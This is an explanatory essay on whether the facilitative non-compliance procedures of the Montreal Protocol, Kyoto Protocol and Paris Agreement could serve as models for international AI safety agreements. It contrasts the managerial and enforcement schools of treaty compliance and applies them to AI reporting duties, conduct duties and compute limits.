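# Facilitative non-compliance procedures from environmental treaties as models for AI agreements

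## What a facilitative non-compliance procedure is

A non-compliance procedure is the process by which the members of a treaty examine and respond to a member's failure to meet its obligations, separately from courts and arbitration. In a facilitative procedure, the treaty's officials help the member comply by asking what went wrong, offering advice or money, and agreeing on a plan with dates. Penalties come late, if at all. Governments developed this method in environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, provided the model, and governments later adapted it for two climate treaties, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

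Researchers have begun to draft international agreements on the safety of advanced AI. Negotiators will have to decide what happens when a state fails to meet its obligations, and the method used in environmental treaties is one option.

### What the general law offers

Under the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state breaches an international obligation when its conduct does not conform to what the obligation requires. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the Articles to set out the general rules. The definition does not require bad intent, so a state can be in breach because a ministry lost its records, not only because the government hid a factory. The state must then stop the breach, keep performing the obligation, and repair the injury by restoring what was there before, paying compensation or acknowledging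 the fault. If it does none of this, other states have a few remedies.

When a state breaches a treaty, the other members can sometimes stop performing it themselves. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which set out general rules for treaties in 1969, permits this only after a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A late report would seldom qualify. If the treaty has many members, all the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other member can suspend its own performance if this is the kind of treaty in which one member's breach radically changes the position of all the rest, and disarmament treaties are the usual example. The suspending state must normally give notice and wait three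 months for objections.

A state can also take countermeasures, which means temporarily withholding something it owes the offender, perhaps under a different agreement. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end once the offender complies. Before taking them, the state must call on the offender to comply and offer to negotiate, unless its rights need urgent protection. The right to take countermeasures belongs to an injured state. Other states may demand that the breach stop, but the Articles leave open what more they may do. Finally, states can go to court or arbitration if both sides have consented to the tribunal's jurisdiction.

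These remedies work best for bargains in which each side gives the other something and can take it back. An ozone treaty does not work that way. If one country makes more of a restricted refrigerant than the treaty allows, a neighbour that retaliates by making more of its own damages the ozone layer for everyone, itself included. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* gives this lack of reciprocity as the reason two-sided dispute settlement may suit global environmental problems poorly. Retaliating through trade avoids further damage to the ozone layer, but the harm from the original violation is spread thinly over nearly two hundred countries, so it is hard to name the injured state. Any government that retaliates would also bear the whole burden of an action that benefits every country.

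A court judgment settles who was at fault and who owes what, often years afterwards, while the other parties mainly want the excess to stop. Many failures come from a lack of capacity, such as staff or equipment, which a judgment doesn't supply. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures* also mentions a less flattering reason for the popularity of compliance committees, which is that states keep more control over a committee than over a court, and its decisions have weaker consequences.

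Early proposals for the ozone procedure relied on ordinary dispute settlement. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) circulated two drafts in its *Note on procedures and institutional mechanism for determining non-compliance* (1989). Finland proposed a conciliation commission that would issue a recommendation within five months. The United States proposed a system in which one party could file a complaint against another, with evidence. If the accused party disputed the complaint, the case would go to arbitration, conciliation or the International Court of Justice. The parties could then recommend that the offender cut its production below its limit by a multiple of the excess. Comments from Senegal and Spain also tied the procedure to dispute settlement, but asked for training and technology transfer to help developing countries comply. The eventual procedure kept complaints between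 parties, removed the need for a court, and listed assistance first among its measures. Both the Montreal and the Kyoto procedures leave their treaties' dispute settlement clauses intact.

### One missed report, from deadline to decision

A party is a state, or a regional organisation such as the European Union, that has accepted a treaty's obligations. The parties make political decisions at a regular meeting of the parties, called a "conference" in the climate treaties. Between meetings, a secretariat of permanent staff collects reports and handles correspondence. A small elected body, the compliance committee, examines individual cases. Montreal's committee consists of ten states, while Kyoto's has twenty members and Paris's has twelve, all of whom serve as individual experts.

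An invented country, Tervia, belongs to a treaty like the Montreal Protocol and must report its annual chemical imports by 30 September. It submits nothing by that date, which is a reporting failure. Nobody yet knows whether Tervia has also committed a substantive breach, by exceeding a limit or failing to take an action the treaty requires. Nobody knows whether there has been deliberate cheating either, which is a substantive breach that a government or firm chooses and conceals.

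The trigger is the event or submission that opens a case. Here the secretariat notices the gap and writes to Tervia. Under UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), which contains Montreal's rules, a party has three months to respond, and the secretariat passes the matter to the committee if letters and diplomatic contacts do not settle it. Another party could also have raised the matter, with supporting information, or Tervia could have reported itself. Parties do sometimes report themselves, including for breaches more serious than late paperwork. A 2025 entry in UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* records that Israel disclosed consuming 4.33 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons in 2024, against a limit of 1.6. These are refrigerant gases, and the tonnage is weighted by how much they harm ozone. Israel added that it was working on a plan to return to compliance, but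 the plan was not ready in time for the committee's meeting.

Tervia replies in January that the one official who compiled the customs data has left and the replacement cannot open the database. The committee, which meets twice a year, takes up the case in July and tries to establish the facts and the likely causes. Tervia's delegates can present their case, but under all three treaties they cannot take part in drafting the conclusions.

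The committee then proposes a measure. A facilitative measure helps the party, for example through a discussion of causes, technical advice, money for a data clerk, or an action plan with benchmarks (a dated schedule of steps and maximum quantities). An enforcement measure takes something away from the party, such as a treaty right or access to trade. For Tervia, the committee recommends training and a new deadline for the figures. The meeting of the parties adopts the recommendation in early November, thirteen months after the missed deadline.

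Tervia sends its data in December, and the secretariat compares them with the limit. The case ends if the figures are within the limit. Otherwise, the committee has a substantive breach to deal with, and the sequence starts again. If Tervia had ignored the decision, the next meeting could have issued a formal caution.

### How the three committees differ

The stages are much the same in every treaty, but the powers differ. UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* sets out the possible responses under Montreal. The United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) contain the rules for Kyoto, and the UN climate convention (UNFCCC)'s *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* contain those for Paris.

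| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of treaty | 1987 | 1997 | 2015 |
| Year of procedure | 1992 (current text 1998) | 2005 | 2018 |
| Who can open a case | Another party, the secretariat, or the party itself | Expert reviewers, another party, or the party itself | The party itself, or the committee, chiefly when a mandatory plan or report is missing |
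| Strongest measure | Suspension of treaty rights, including trade | Loss of 1.3 tonnes of future allowance per excess tonne, and a ban on selling emission permits | A finding of fact or a recommended action plan |
| Who decides | The meeting of the parties, on the committee's advice | The committee, through its enforcement branch for the strongest measures | The committee |

Only Kyoto's committee could impose a penalty without the agreement of the assembled parties. Montreal's heaviest measure is severe, but the other governments must agree to use it. The Paris rules bar penalties and sanctions, and no party can bring a case against another.

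### Three kinds of AI obligation

An AI agreement could contain three very different kinds of duties. Reporting duties would require a state to share information, such as details of serious AI incidents or the location and size of large computing sites. Conduct duties would require it to ensure that certain measures are in place, such as testing models before release or safeguarding them against theft and misuse. Hard limits would forbid anything above a set threshold. A compute limit caps the computing power that developers may use to train or run a model, and a capability limit caps what the model may be able to do.

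The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how these duties might fit together. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took roughly four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility, and mandatory reporting would help the authorities find existing chips. The treaty's main purpose is to enforce the hard limit, and the other duties are largely there so that compliance can be checked.

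Reporting duties have close counterparts in the environmental treaties, such as annual figures on chemicals, emissions inventories and the climate plans that each party to the Paris Agreement must submit. Hard limits do too, in the ozone phase-out schedules and Kyoto's emission targets. Conduct duties have fewer, but one is Kyoto's requirement that states measure their emissions by agreed methods. Most frontier developers, which build the most capable models, are companies, so a state would usually owe any of these duties for a company's conduct rather than its own.

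The law of breach also applies differently to hard limits on AI than to limits on refrigerants. Extra refrigerant from one country gives the others no particular reason to make more, but if one state breaks a compute limit and trains a far stronger model, its rivals may decide that they can no longer keep to the limit themselves. This is close to the disarmament case, in which the Vienna Convention lets every other member suspend its own performance. Suspension, the ordinary remedy for breach, would then be a credible threat, as it never was for ozone, but carrying it out would end the limit.

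### Help, penalties or both

The parties to an AI agreement would need to decide how to respond when one of them fails to meet a duty, and whether the response should depend on which duty it is. The managerial school holds that cooperation should come first, because most breaches come from incapacity, unclear rules or delay. The enforcement school holds that states will keep a treaty that demands large sacrifices only if the other parties punish cheating. A two-track design would use facilitation for breaches of some obligations, such as reporting duties, and enforcement for others, such as hard limits. Much of the disagreement depends on facts: whether a committee can detect hidden cheating, how much a party could gain by cheating, how long the others can safely wait, and how firmly states control their developers.

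Few writers have examined these committees as models for AI. The usual precedents are military and nuclear. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) catalogues proposals that borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency and from treaties on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from five security arrangements, none of them environmental, and leaves responses to confirmed non-compliance for future work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but for their terms on termination and withdrawal. The responses to breaches that Finke finds in the existing literature are not facilitative. They are either sanctions and referral to the UN Security Council, or technical keys with which signatories could halt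 one another's AI development.

Work that uses environmental treaties as models for AI tends to focus on features other than their non-compliance procedures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and money for developing countries. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* (2026) looks to the Paris Agreement for a middle way between imposing goals on states and letting each choose its own. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) comes closer to the subject, preferring a framework convention with specific obligations and implementation mechanisms.

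Voigt and Foster (2024) make the most direct argument for using the method outside environmental law. In *Lessons from the Paris Agreement for International Pandemic Law and Beyond*, they argue that facilitative, non-punitive mechanisms now have a stronger theoretical basis than ever, and propose extending them to pandemic law and other problems that affect all states. A comparison with AI has to draw on separate bodies of work: the case records of the environmental committees, the long-running debate among lawyers and political scientists about why states comply, and AI treaty proposals whose drafters mostly had arms control in mind.

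## The case for cooperative handling

The best-known argument for helping a state before punishing it comes from two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argued that governments generally mean to keep the treaties they sign, that most breaches are not deliberate, and that a treaty can survive a fair number of them. Their later book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995), called the resulting approach the "managerial" model. Downs, a critic of the managerial school, sums it up in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* as holding that formal enforcement provisions are "almost irrelevant". *On Compliance* took a milder position, which played down formal enforcement but made an exception for "egregious cases".

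### Why governments usually comply

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to comply with treaties. They treat this as a working assumption and prefer it because it is more useful to people trying to improve compliance. They doubt that anyone could measure how often states comply, and ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The rival claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is just as hard to test.

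They also explain why they find it plausible. Officials have little time, so once a treaty is in force they follow it by default, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade the rest. Treaties also tend to suit the states that sign them, because no state has to sign and negotiators consult widely at home. Before the 1985 ozone convention, the US State Department cleared its position with the Commerce and Energy departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies.

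Finally, governments feel bound by law, and they react more strongly to an act that breaks a promise than to the same act when no promise was made. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building national missile defences. Chayes and Chayes suggest that without the treaty, the United States would have answered a Soviet missile defence with some matching military move. Building one in breach of the treaty would have damaged all areas of the relationship between the two countries.

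Compliance does not guarantee that a treaty works. Members of the whaling convention stayed within their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. A compute limit set too high could fail in the same way even if every state obeyed it.

### Breaches without bad intent

Chayes and Chayes trace most apparent breaches to ambiguous rules, a lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take.

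The ABM Treaty shows how ambiguity arises. It required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. A lawyer could have argued either that this complied or that it did not. More detail helps only to a point, because precise rules create loopholes. In the 1980s the United States tested parts of a space-based missile defence after its own lawyers had checked each test against classified rules that no Soviet lawyer had seen. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar tests by the Soviet Union.

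Capacity matters most when a treaty regulates private activity. Any state can refrain from exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but it needs laws, inspectors, money and technical judgement to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations and cars. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their chemical consumption, as it required. Most of the others were developing countries, and an expert group concluded that they lacked the knowledge to collect the data. Rich states can fail too. Iraq bought supplies for its nuclear weapons programme from companies in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were as willing and able as any to control such exports.

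Time lags are the simplest of the three causes. A treaty that restructures an industry takes years to carry out, and many states will not yet comply halfway through. Drafters often allow for this with transition periods. They may also start with weak duties and tighten them later, as governments did for ozone. The 1985 convention required only cooperation on research and policy, the 1987 protocol required a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by that date.

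Chayes and Chayes compare all three causes to defences in a court case. A state can plead them, but the other parties can reject the plea, and the defence works only if the state is acting in good faith.

### The trouble with sanctions

If most breaches have such causes, penalties often address the wrong problem. Sanctions are also expensive to impose, hard to organise and doubtful in their effect, so governments rarely use them. *The New Sovereignty* rejects the search for treaties with "teeth" on these grounds. Usually only a powerful state can lead sanctions, so they fall unevenly and can look illegitimate. Chayes and Chayes point to Section 301, a US law that authorises trade sanctions against countries that break world trade rules. Critics regard the law itself as a violation of those rules, because members had agreed to settle disputes jointly.

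As an alternative, Chayes and Chayes propose persistent questioning, which they call "jawboning". The other parties ask the state to explain its conduct, examine the explanation, and offer to remove the obstacle to compliance, either by clarifying an unclear rule or by supplying money or skills the state lacks. An honest state will probably return to compliance during this process, while a dishonest one gradually runs out of excuses until it must either comply or defy the treaty openly. Chayes and Chayes think open defiance is uncomfortable even for a powerful government.

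One example is the radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union built it about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and maintained for years that it was for tracking objects in space, which the ABM Treaty allowed. It eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

But their examples also involve considerable pressure. The United States had tied progress on future arms agreements to the Krasnoyarsk dispute. Japan agreed to halt whaling temporarily after the United States threatened trade sanctions. It gave up ivory imports after hints of sanctions and a threat to hold a conference somewhere other than Kyoto. These cases are better evidence for persuasion backed by the threat of consequences than for persuasion alone.

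### Membership and honesty

Cooperative handling may also affect who joins a treaty. Chayes and Chayes observe that states do not negotiate believing they can routinely ignore the result, so a government that doubts its ability to comply may refuse strict terms or stay out. A promise of help makes joining less risky. The Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose parties agreed to pay a significant part of developing countries' extra costs of compliance.

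Cooperative handling also encourages candour, because a government has more reason to admit a problem if doing so brings help. Suppose that Tervia, the invented country with the missing customs data, has also joined an AI agreement and promised to make its companies guard their models. Thieves copy a powerful model from a poorly secured laboratory, and only Tervia's government knows. The penalty for the lapse is 100 units, or 200 if a state is caught hiding it, and the chance of being caught is one in ten. Tervia faces an expected penalty of 20 if it stays silent and a certain penalty of 100 if it confesses, so it should confess only if it receives help worth more than 80. If confessing carried no penalty, even modest help would be enough.

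If inspectors are good enough that the chance of discovery is above one half, Tervia does better to confess even at the full penalty. The argument that leniency encourages candour is therefore strongest where outsiders can see little, which is also where a dishonest state can hide most easily. The argument does not extend to deliberate cheating, because a cheat who confesses usually gives up the gains from cheating, and technical advice is a poor substitute for them. A government may also keep quiet to protect military or commercial secrets, even if there is no penalty for confessing.

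### The argument applied to AI

An AI agreement would use terms that no committee had interpreted. If it required "adequate" testing or reports of "serious" incidents, honest governments could read those words differently. They could also disagree about measurements, because a capability limit depends on tests of what a model can do, and two competent regulators might get different results from the same model. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a group that included Chinese and European researchers, describes the indicators and platforms for monitoring the safety of AI applications as not yet mature.

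Many governments would also be short of expertise. According to the same report, countries in the Global North have 75% of the world's most powerful supercomputers and all of Africa has less than 1%. It adds that 118 of the 193 UN members took part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance. A state with few specialists and no part in writing the rules could easily submit a poor report without hiding anything.

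Honest reporting may matter more under an AI agreement than under the ozone treaty. Tervia's refrigerant import figures mainly show whether Tervia is complying, whereas an honest account of how an AI safeguard failed could help every country whose companies use similar safeguards. The World Internet Conference wants governments and companies to share information about safety incidents so that others get early warning. A committee that punished each admission would probably hear about fewer incidents.

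Together, these premises suggest that many early failures to comply with an AI agreement would occur in good faith, and that the committee would need the state's own information to recognise them. The committee should therefore start by asking questions and offering help, and become more suspicious as it rules out innocent explanations.

Repeated failures could also show the parties that a rule needs changing. For more than two decades, treaties on oil pollution limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but compliance was hard to check. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water. Port authorities could see whether a ship had the tanks, and compliance came close to 100%. An AI agreement could similarly replace a vague duty of care with a requirement that an inspector can observe, such as particular security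 equipment at a computing site.

### How far the proposals for AI go

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out broad commitments and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention for AI, and their reasons are close to those of the managerial school. Vague duties make it easier for rival blocs to join the same treaty. Regulators also do not yet know what AI systems will be able to do or which responses will work, and a detailed treaty could lock in early mistakes for decades because treaties are hard to amend.

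Villalobos and Maas acknowledge several drawbacks. Some states may do only the minimum, or join the convention and then refuse the protocols. Protocols can also be slow to take effect. Kyoto entered into force eleven years after its parent climate convention and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after, although the Montreal Protocol followed the ozone convention by four months. Villalobos and Maas think that AI may pose risks that are more immediate or harder to repair than those of climate change, and they question whether the world can safely start with vague duties.

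The proposed convention is a hybrid. Where states already agree, it would contain specific obligations, including bans on certain highly advanced systems, and an international institution would verify compliance immediately. It would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, so the gradual method would apply only to unsettled questions. States that met the convention's standards could gain access to other members' markets and to some benefits of AI. Withdrawing market access from a state would be an enforcement measure, even if the treaty did not call it one.

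The World Internet Conference report relies more on review. It proposes a "dynamic governance participation evaluation" that would continuously assess how far each state takes part in global AI governance and follows its rules. Violations would damage a state's international reputation, and the stated aim is to give non-compliance heavier consequences. The proposal draws on the World Trade Organization's regular reviews of members' trade policies, among other models. The report also proposes training, funding and lighter duties for less developed countries, which the managerial school would welcome.

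Public assessment is still a mild penalty. If a state's rating falls whenever it admits an incident, a government that cares about its rating has a reason to admit fewer. Assessors could reduce this problem by rating how promptly and fully states report incidents, not how many they report. The report also goes well beyond persuasion elsewhere. It calls for binding ways to settle disputes and for emergency measures that could suspend hazardous research, restrict flows of money or halt a dangerous deployment.

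Neither proposal is purely facilitative. Both use cooperative methods to bring states in and help them comply, and then add some form of pressure.

### Which AI duties the argument fits

The case for handling non-compliance with AI agreements cooperatively rests on two kinds of premise. The first concerns states in general, which are said to comply with most treaties and to find sanctions costly. These claims come from experience with other treaties, and critics object that states may comply well mainly because they choose undemanding ones. The second concerns AI at present, and holds that the rules will be vague, the tests immature and many governments short of experts. These claims are easier to check, but they may stop being true. For example, once a committee has interpreted "serious incident" in fifty cases, a state can less easily blame its non-compliance on the vagueness of the term.

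The premise about expertise is also limited because the governments with the fewest specialists are generally not the ones whose companies build the most capable models. Lack of capacity may explain why a small state files no report, but it is much less likely to explain an oversized training run in a country with leading laboratories. Such a country could still fail to control a company, as West Germany failed to control some exporters, so the excuse would deserve consideration.

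Reporting duties suit the cooperative method best. They are often unclear at first, they require trained staff, and they are useful only if states report honestly. Conduct duties, such as securing models against theft, fit fairly well while standards are unsettled. Hard limits fit worst. A numerical compute limit is harder to misread, although states could still argue about how to count compute. States might be excused for taking time to move existing chips to monitored sites, but a ban on training runs larger than any yet attempted does not require them to wind down an industry.

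Chayes and Chayes accept that tolerance should depend on the stakes. They compare most treaties to a motorway speed limit, which still works even though the police ignore drivers slightly above it. They expect stricter standards where states rely heavily on one another's compliance, above all in security. Even there they found some tolerance, since the ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. They argue this was because the radar threatened neither American security nor the basic bargain that neither side would build a missile defence. To show the same tolerance for a breach of a compute limit, the other parties would need to believe that the resulting model posed no greater threat.

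## The case for penalties

The enforcement school accepts that states keep most of their treaties without much threat of punishment, but disputes what this proves. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that governments choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. A state gains almost nothing by breaking such a treaty, so it complies whether or not anyone would punish a violation. Its good record is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave under a treaty that required much more.

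"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" compares the managerial school to a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. Her district has already reduced orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears few mistakes in either. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

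### Depth of cooperation

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so they suggest estimating it from the state's behaviour when it signed, or from the trend up to that point. If a country emits 100 tonnes of a gas and is on course to emit 90, a limit of 88 is shallow and a limit of 40 is deep. The country could comply perfectly with either limit, but only the second would reduce its emissions much below what they would have been anyway.

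By this measure, Downs and colleagues find that many treaties that countries comply with are shallow. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. A later agreement, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues also count the Montreal Protocol as shallow, citing the economist Scott Barrett's doubts that it achieved much more than countries would have done separately. They wrote in 1996, before developing countries had to start cuts, so their judgement covers only the protocol's early years. Some firms later found it worthwhile to secretly make CFC-11, a banned gas.

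Deeper treaties need stronger punishments because they make cheating more tempting. Suppose Tervia and a neighbour sign a modest treaty worth 10 units a year to each. Tervia could gain an extra 15 units by cheating for a year, after which the neighbour would find out and suspend the treaty. A two-year suspension would cost Tervia 20 units, so the threat of one is enough to deter it from cheating.

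A stricter treaty is worth 20 a year to each country, but Tervia could gain 100 by cheating, because its neighbour has given up more. If Tervia discounts future gains at 5% a year, the suspension must last six years to deter cheating. If an even stricter treaty is worth 25 a year and cheating on it brings 600, no suspension is long enough, because losing 25 a year for ever is equivalent to losing about 500 today.

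Downs and colleagues find this pattern in a model of two countries that start with 100% tariffs. A threat of two periods of retaliation can support a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, above all that the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits.

The punishment must hurt a cheating state at least as much as the state gained by cheating, regardless of how much harm the cheating did to others. It can take any form, and Downs, writing alone two years later, lists fines, withheld loans, and a halt to talks on an unrelated subject. This range of options partly answers the objection that nobody would punish an ozone violation by making more refrigerant, though Downs accepts that each state has less reason to punish as more states join.

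Downs also tested whether states attach stronger penalties to deeper agreements. He and two colleagues reviewed fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named specific sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic courts and agencies. The correlation between the strength of these provisions and depth was a high 0.74. But the researchers scored depth by how much behaviour had changed since each treaty was signed, a measure that Downs calls crude. The correlation cannot show whether penalties produced the changes, or whether governments willing to change more were also more willing to accept penalties.

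The history of trade agreements also supports the case for penalties. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the losing side in a dispute could veto the ruling, and the members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose members can block a ruling only by unanimous agreement. Downs and colleagues believe that the deeper cuts would have been impossible without this change.

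### Breaches that governments choose

Chayes and Chayes traced most treaty breaches to ambiguity, incapacity and delay, but Downs and colleagues describe several that are hard to explain this way. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. All three navies knew how to measure their ships. In fisheries, many of the worst offenders were rich states that could have monitored their fleets. They saw little reason to hold their own fishermen to rules that other countries' fishermen would ignore.

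Even a breach that looks innocent may be partly a choice. Negotiators sometimes leave a term vague because they could not agree on it, and Downs expects states to use the vagueness to excuse breaches later. He would not expect a friendly request for clarification to resolve a disagreement that the negotiations could not. Capacity also depends on government decisions, such as how many inspectors to hire and how closely to supervise them. If a committee responds to each breach with money, other governments may conclude that compliance is not urgent. Paying for a clerk may be the right response to Tervia's missing customs data, but the committee should also ask why Tervia employed only one.

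Downs and colleagues also reinterpret a success that the managerial school often cites, the rule requiring separate ballast tanks on oil tankers. Inspectors could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, so the rule made cheating expensive as well as visible. They doubt that visibility deters anyone unless violations draw a response.

### Demanding treaties without sanctions

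The managerial school can reply that states have kept some demanding treaties without formal sanctions. Neither the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 nor the START treaty of 1991 provided for enforcement. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and START cut the two countries' long-range missiles and bombers by about 30% and their warheads by about 40%.

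Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements of this kind exist, but question whether these two were as deep as they look. The Soviet political system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet behaviour may be a poor guide to what the country would have done without the treaties. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because one can explain away almost any demanding treaty that survives by saying that the states no longer wanted to break it. The INF Treaty also broke down later. Scher and colleagues note that the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance, and that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

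Part of the disagreement is over the definition of enforcement. Lawyers tend to look for penalties in a treaty's text and find few. Downs counts anything that makes cheating less profitable, including the other side's freedom to rebuild its own missiles, so by his definition the INF Treaty did have enforcement. He also argues that the rarity of punishment proves nothing, because a threat that works is never carried out. But punishment would also be rare if threats were irrelevant, so its rarity does not support the enforcement school either.

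Penalties may also do some harm. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites studies of private contracts in which outside coercion seemed to crowd out the parties' own ways of holding each other to a bargain, and explores whether the same could happen between states. If it does, a treaty with a court and a schedule of fines could lose some of the informal trust and retaliation that would otherwise support it.

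These replies show that a deep treaty can last without formal sanctions, at least when events reduce the temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues themselves think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement or enforcement. But negotiators cannot count on such changes. If the temptation remains large, the good compliance record of undemanding treaties is little reason to expect that advice and assistance will be enough.

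### A compute limit between rivals

A binding compute limit would be deep. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, developers had by 2025 trained about 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, that each used more than ten times as many operations as the treaty would allow. The leading companies would have to train with far less compute than they do now, while trusting their rivals to do the same.

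Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Their model for handling breaches is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a security treaty that bans the production and use of chemical weapons. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes an elaborate system of fact-finding backed by sanctions. Under the convention's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, a smaller executive council first asks the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state fails, the conference of all members can suspend the state's rights under the treaty. For serious damage to the treaty's purpose, the conference can recommend collective measures, and it must bring especially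 grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

Scher and colleagues keep this general sequence but speed it up. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, rather than the ten the convention allows. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the treaty's Executive Council for help or for a short-notice inspection. When the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", but the listed responses do not include assistance.

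Protective actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on computing sites. A party may take them against members and non-members if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. Except in emergencies, it should first use measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the draft's conditions, and the council reviews whether the action is necessary and proportionate.

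The council would initially consist of only the United States and China, and MIRI's summary describes it as acting by unanimous consent. Unless the accused state had to abstain, either country could block a finding against itself. In a dispute between the two, enforcement of the draft would therefore depend mainly on what each was prepared to do alone. The chemical weapons treaty gives the equivalent decisions to the conference of all its members, although Scher and colleagues attribute the power to recommend sanctions to that treaty's council.

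This design assumes that a cheat acts deliberately, hides the project and can be deterred only by the prospect of losing it. Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". Yet they also call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat illusory. If every government believed that, they would follow the limit without threats, as they follow the rules for handling emergencies at sea, which nobody gains by breaking. The penalties are needed for governments that expect superintelligence to benefit them, and these governments are harder to deter the more they expect to gain.

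Another difficulty, Downs warns, is that when evidence is uncertain, states may punish a violation that never happened and set off a cycle of retaliation. He prefers to combine a heavy penalty with a demanding standard of proof. The draft has the heavy penalty, but "credible evidence" of an imminent attempt could be a fairly low standard for bombing a data centre. Raising the standard would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack but would also give a real cheat more time.

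### The cost of leaving

A treaty's penalties can be no heavier than the consequences of leaving it, because a state facing a heavier penalty can withdraw, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol. Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team at the Arcadia Impact AI Safety Governance Taskforce, argues that the Paris Agreement failed partly because states could leave it without consequences. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, restricted trade with countries outside it. Schwab recommends that an AI treaty attach serious consequences to withdrawal, for example by tying membership to market access or legal liability.

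The Paris Agreement has no penalties for non-compliance, so easy withdrawal cannot have weakened them. It may instead have harmed the agreement by making the remaining members less confident that others would share the burden. The managerial school would point out that making withdrawal harder may discourage hesitant governments from joining.

Scher and colleagues go much further than Schwab. They would require a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face protective actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such threats can fail, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

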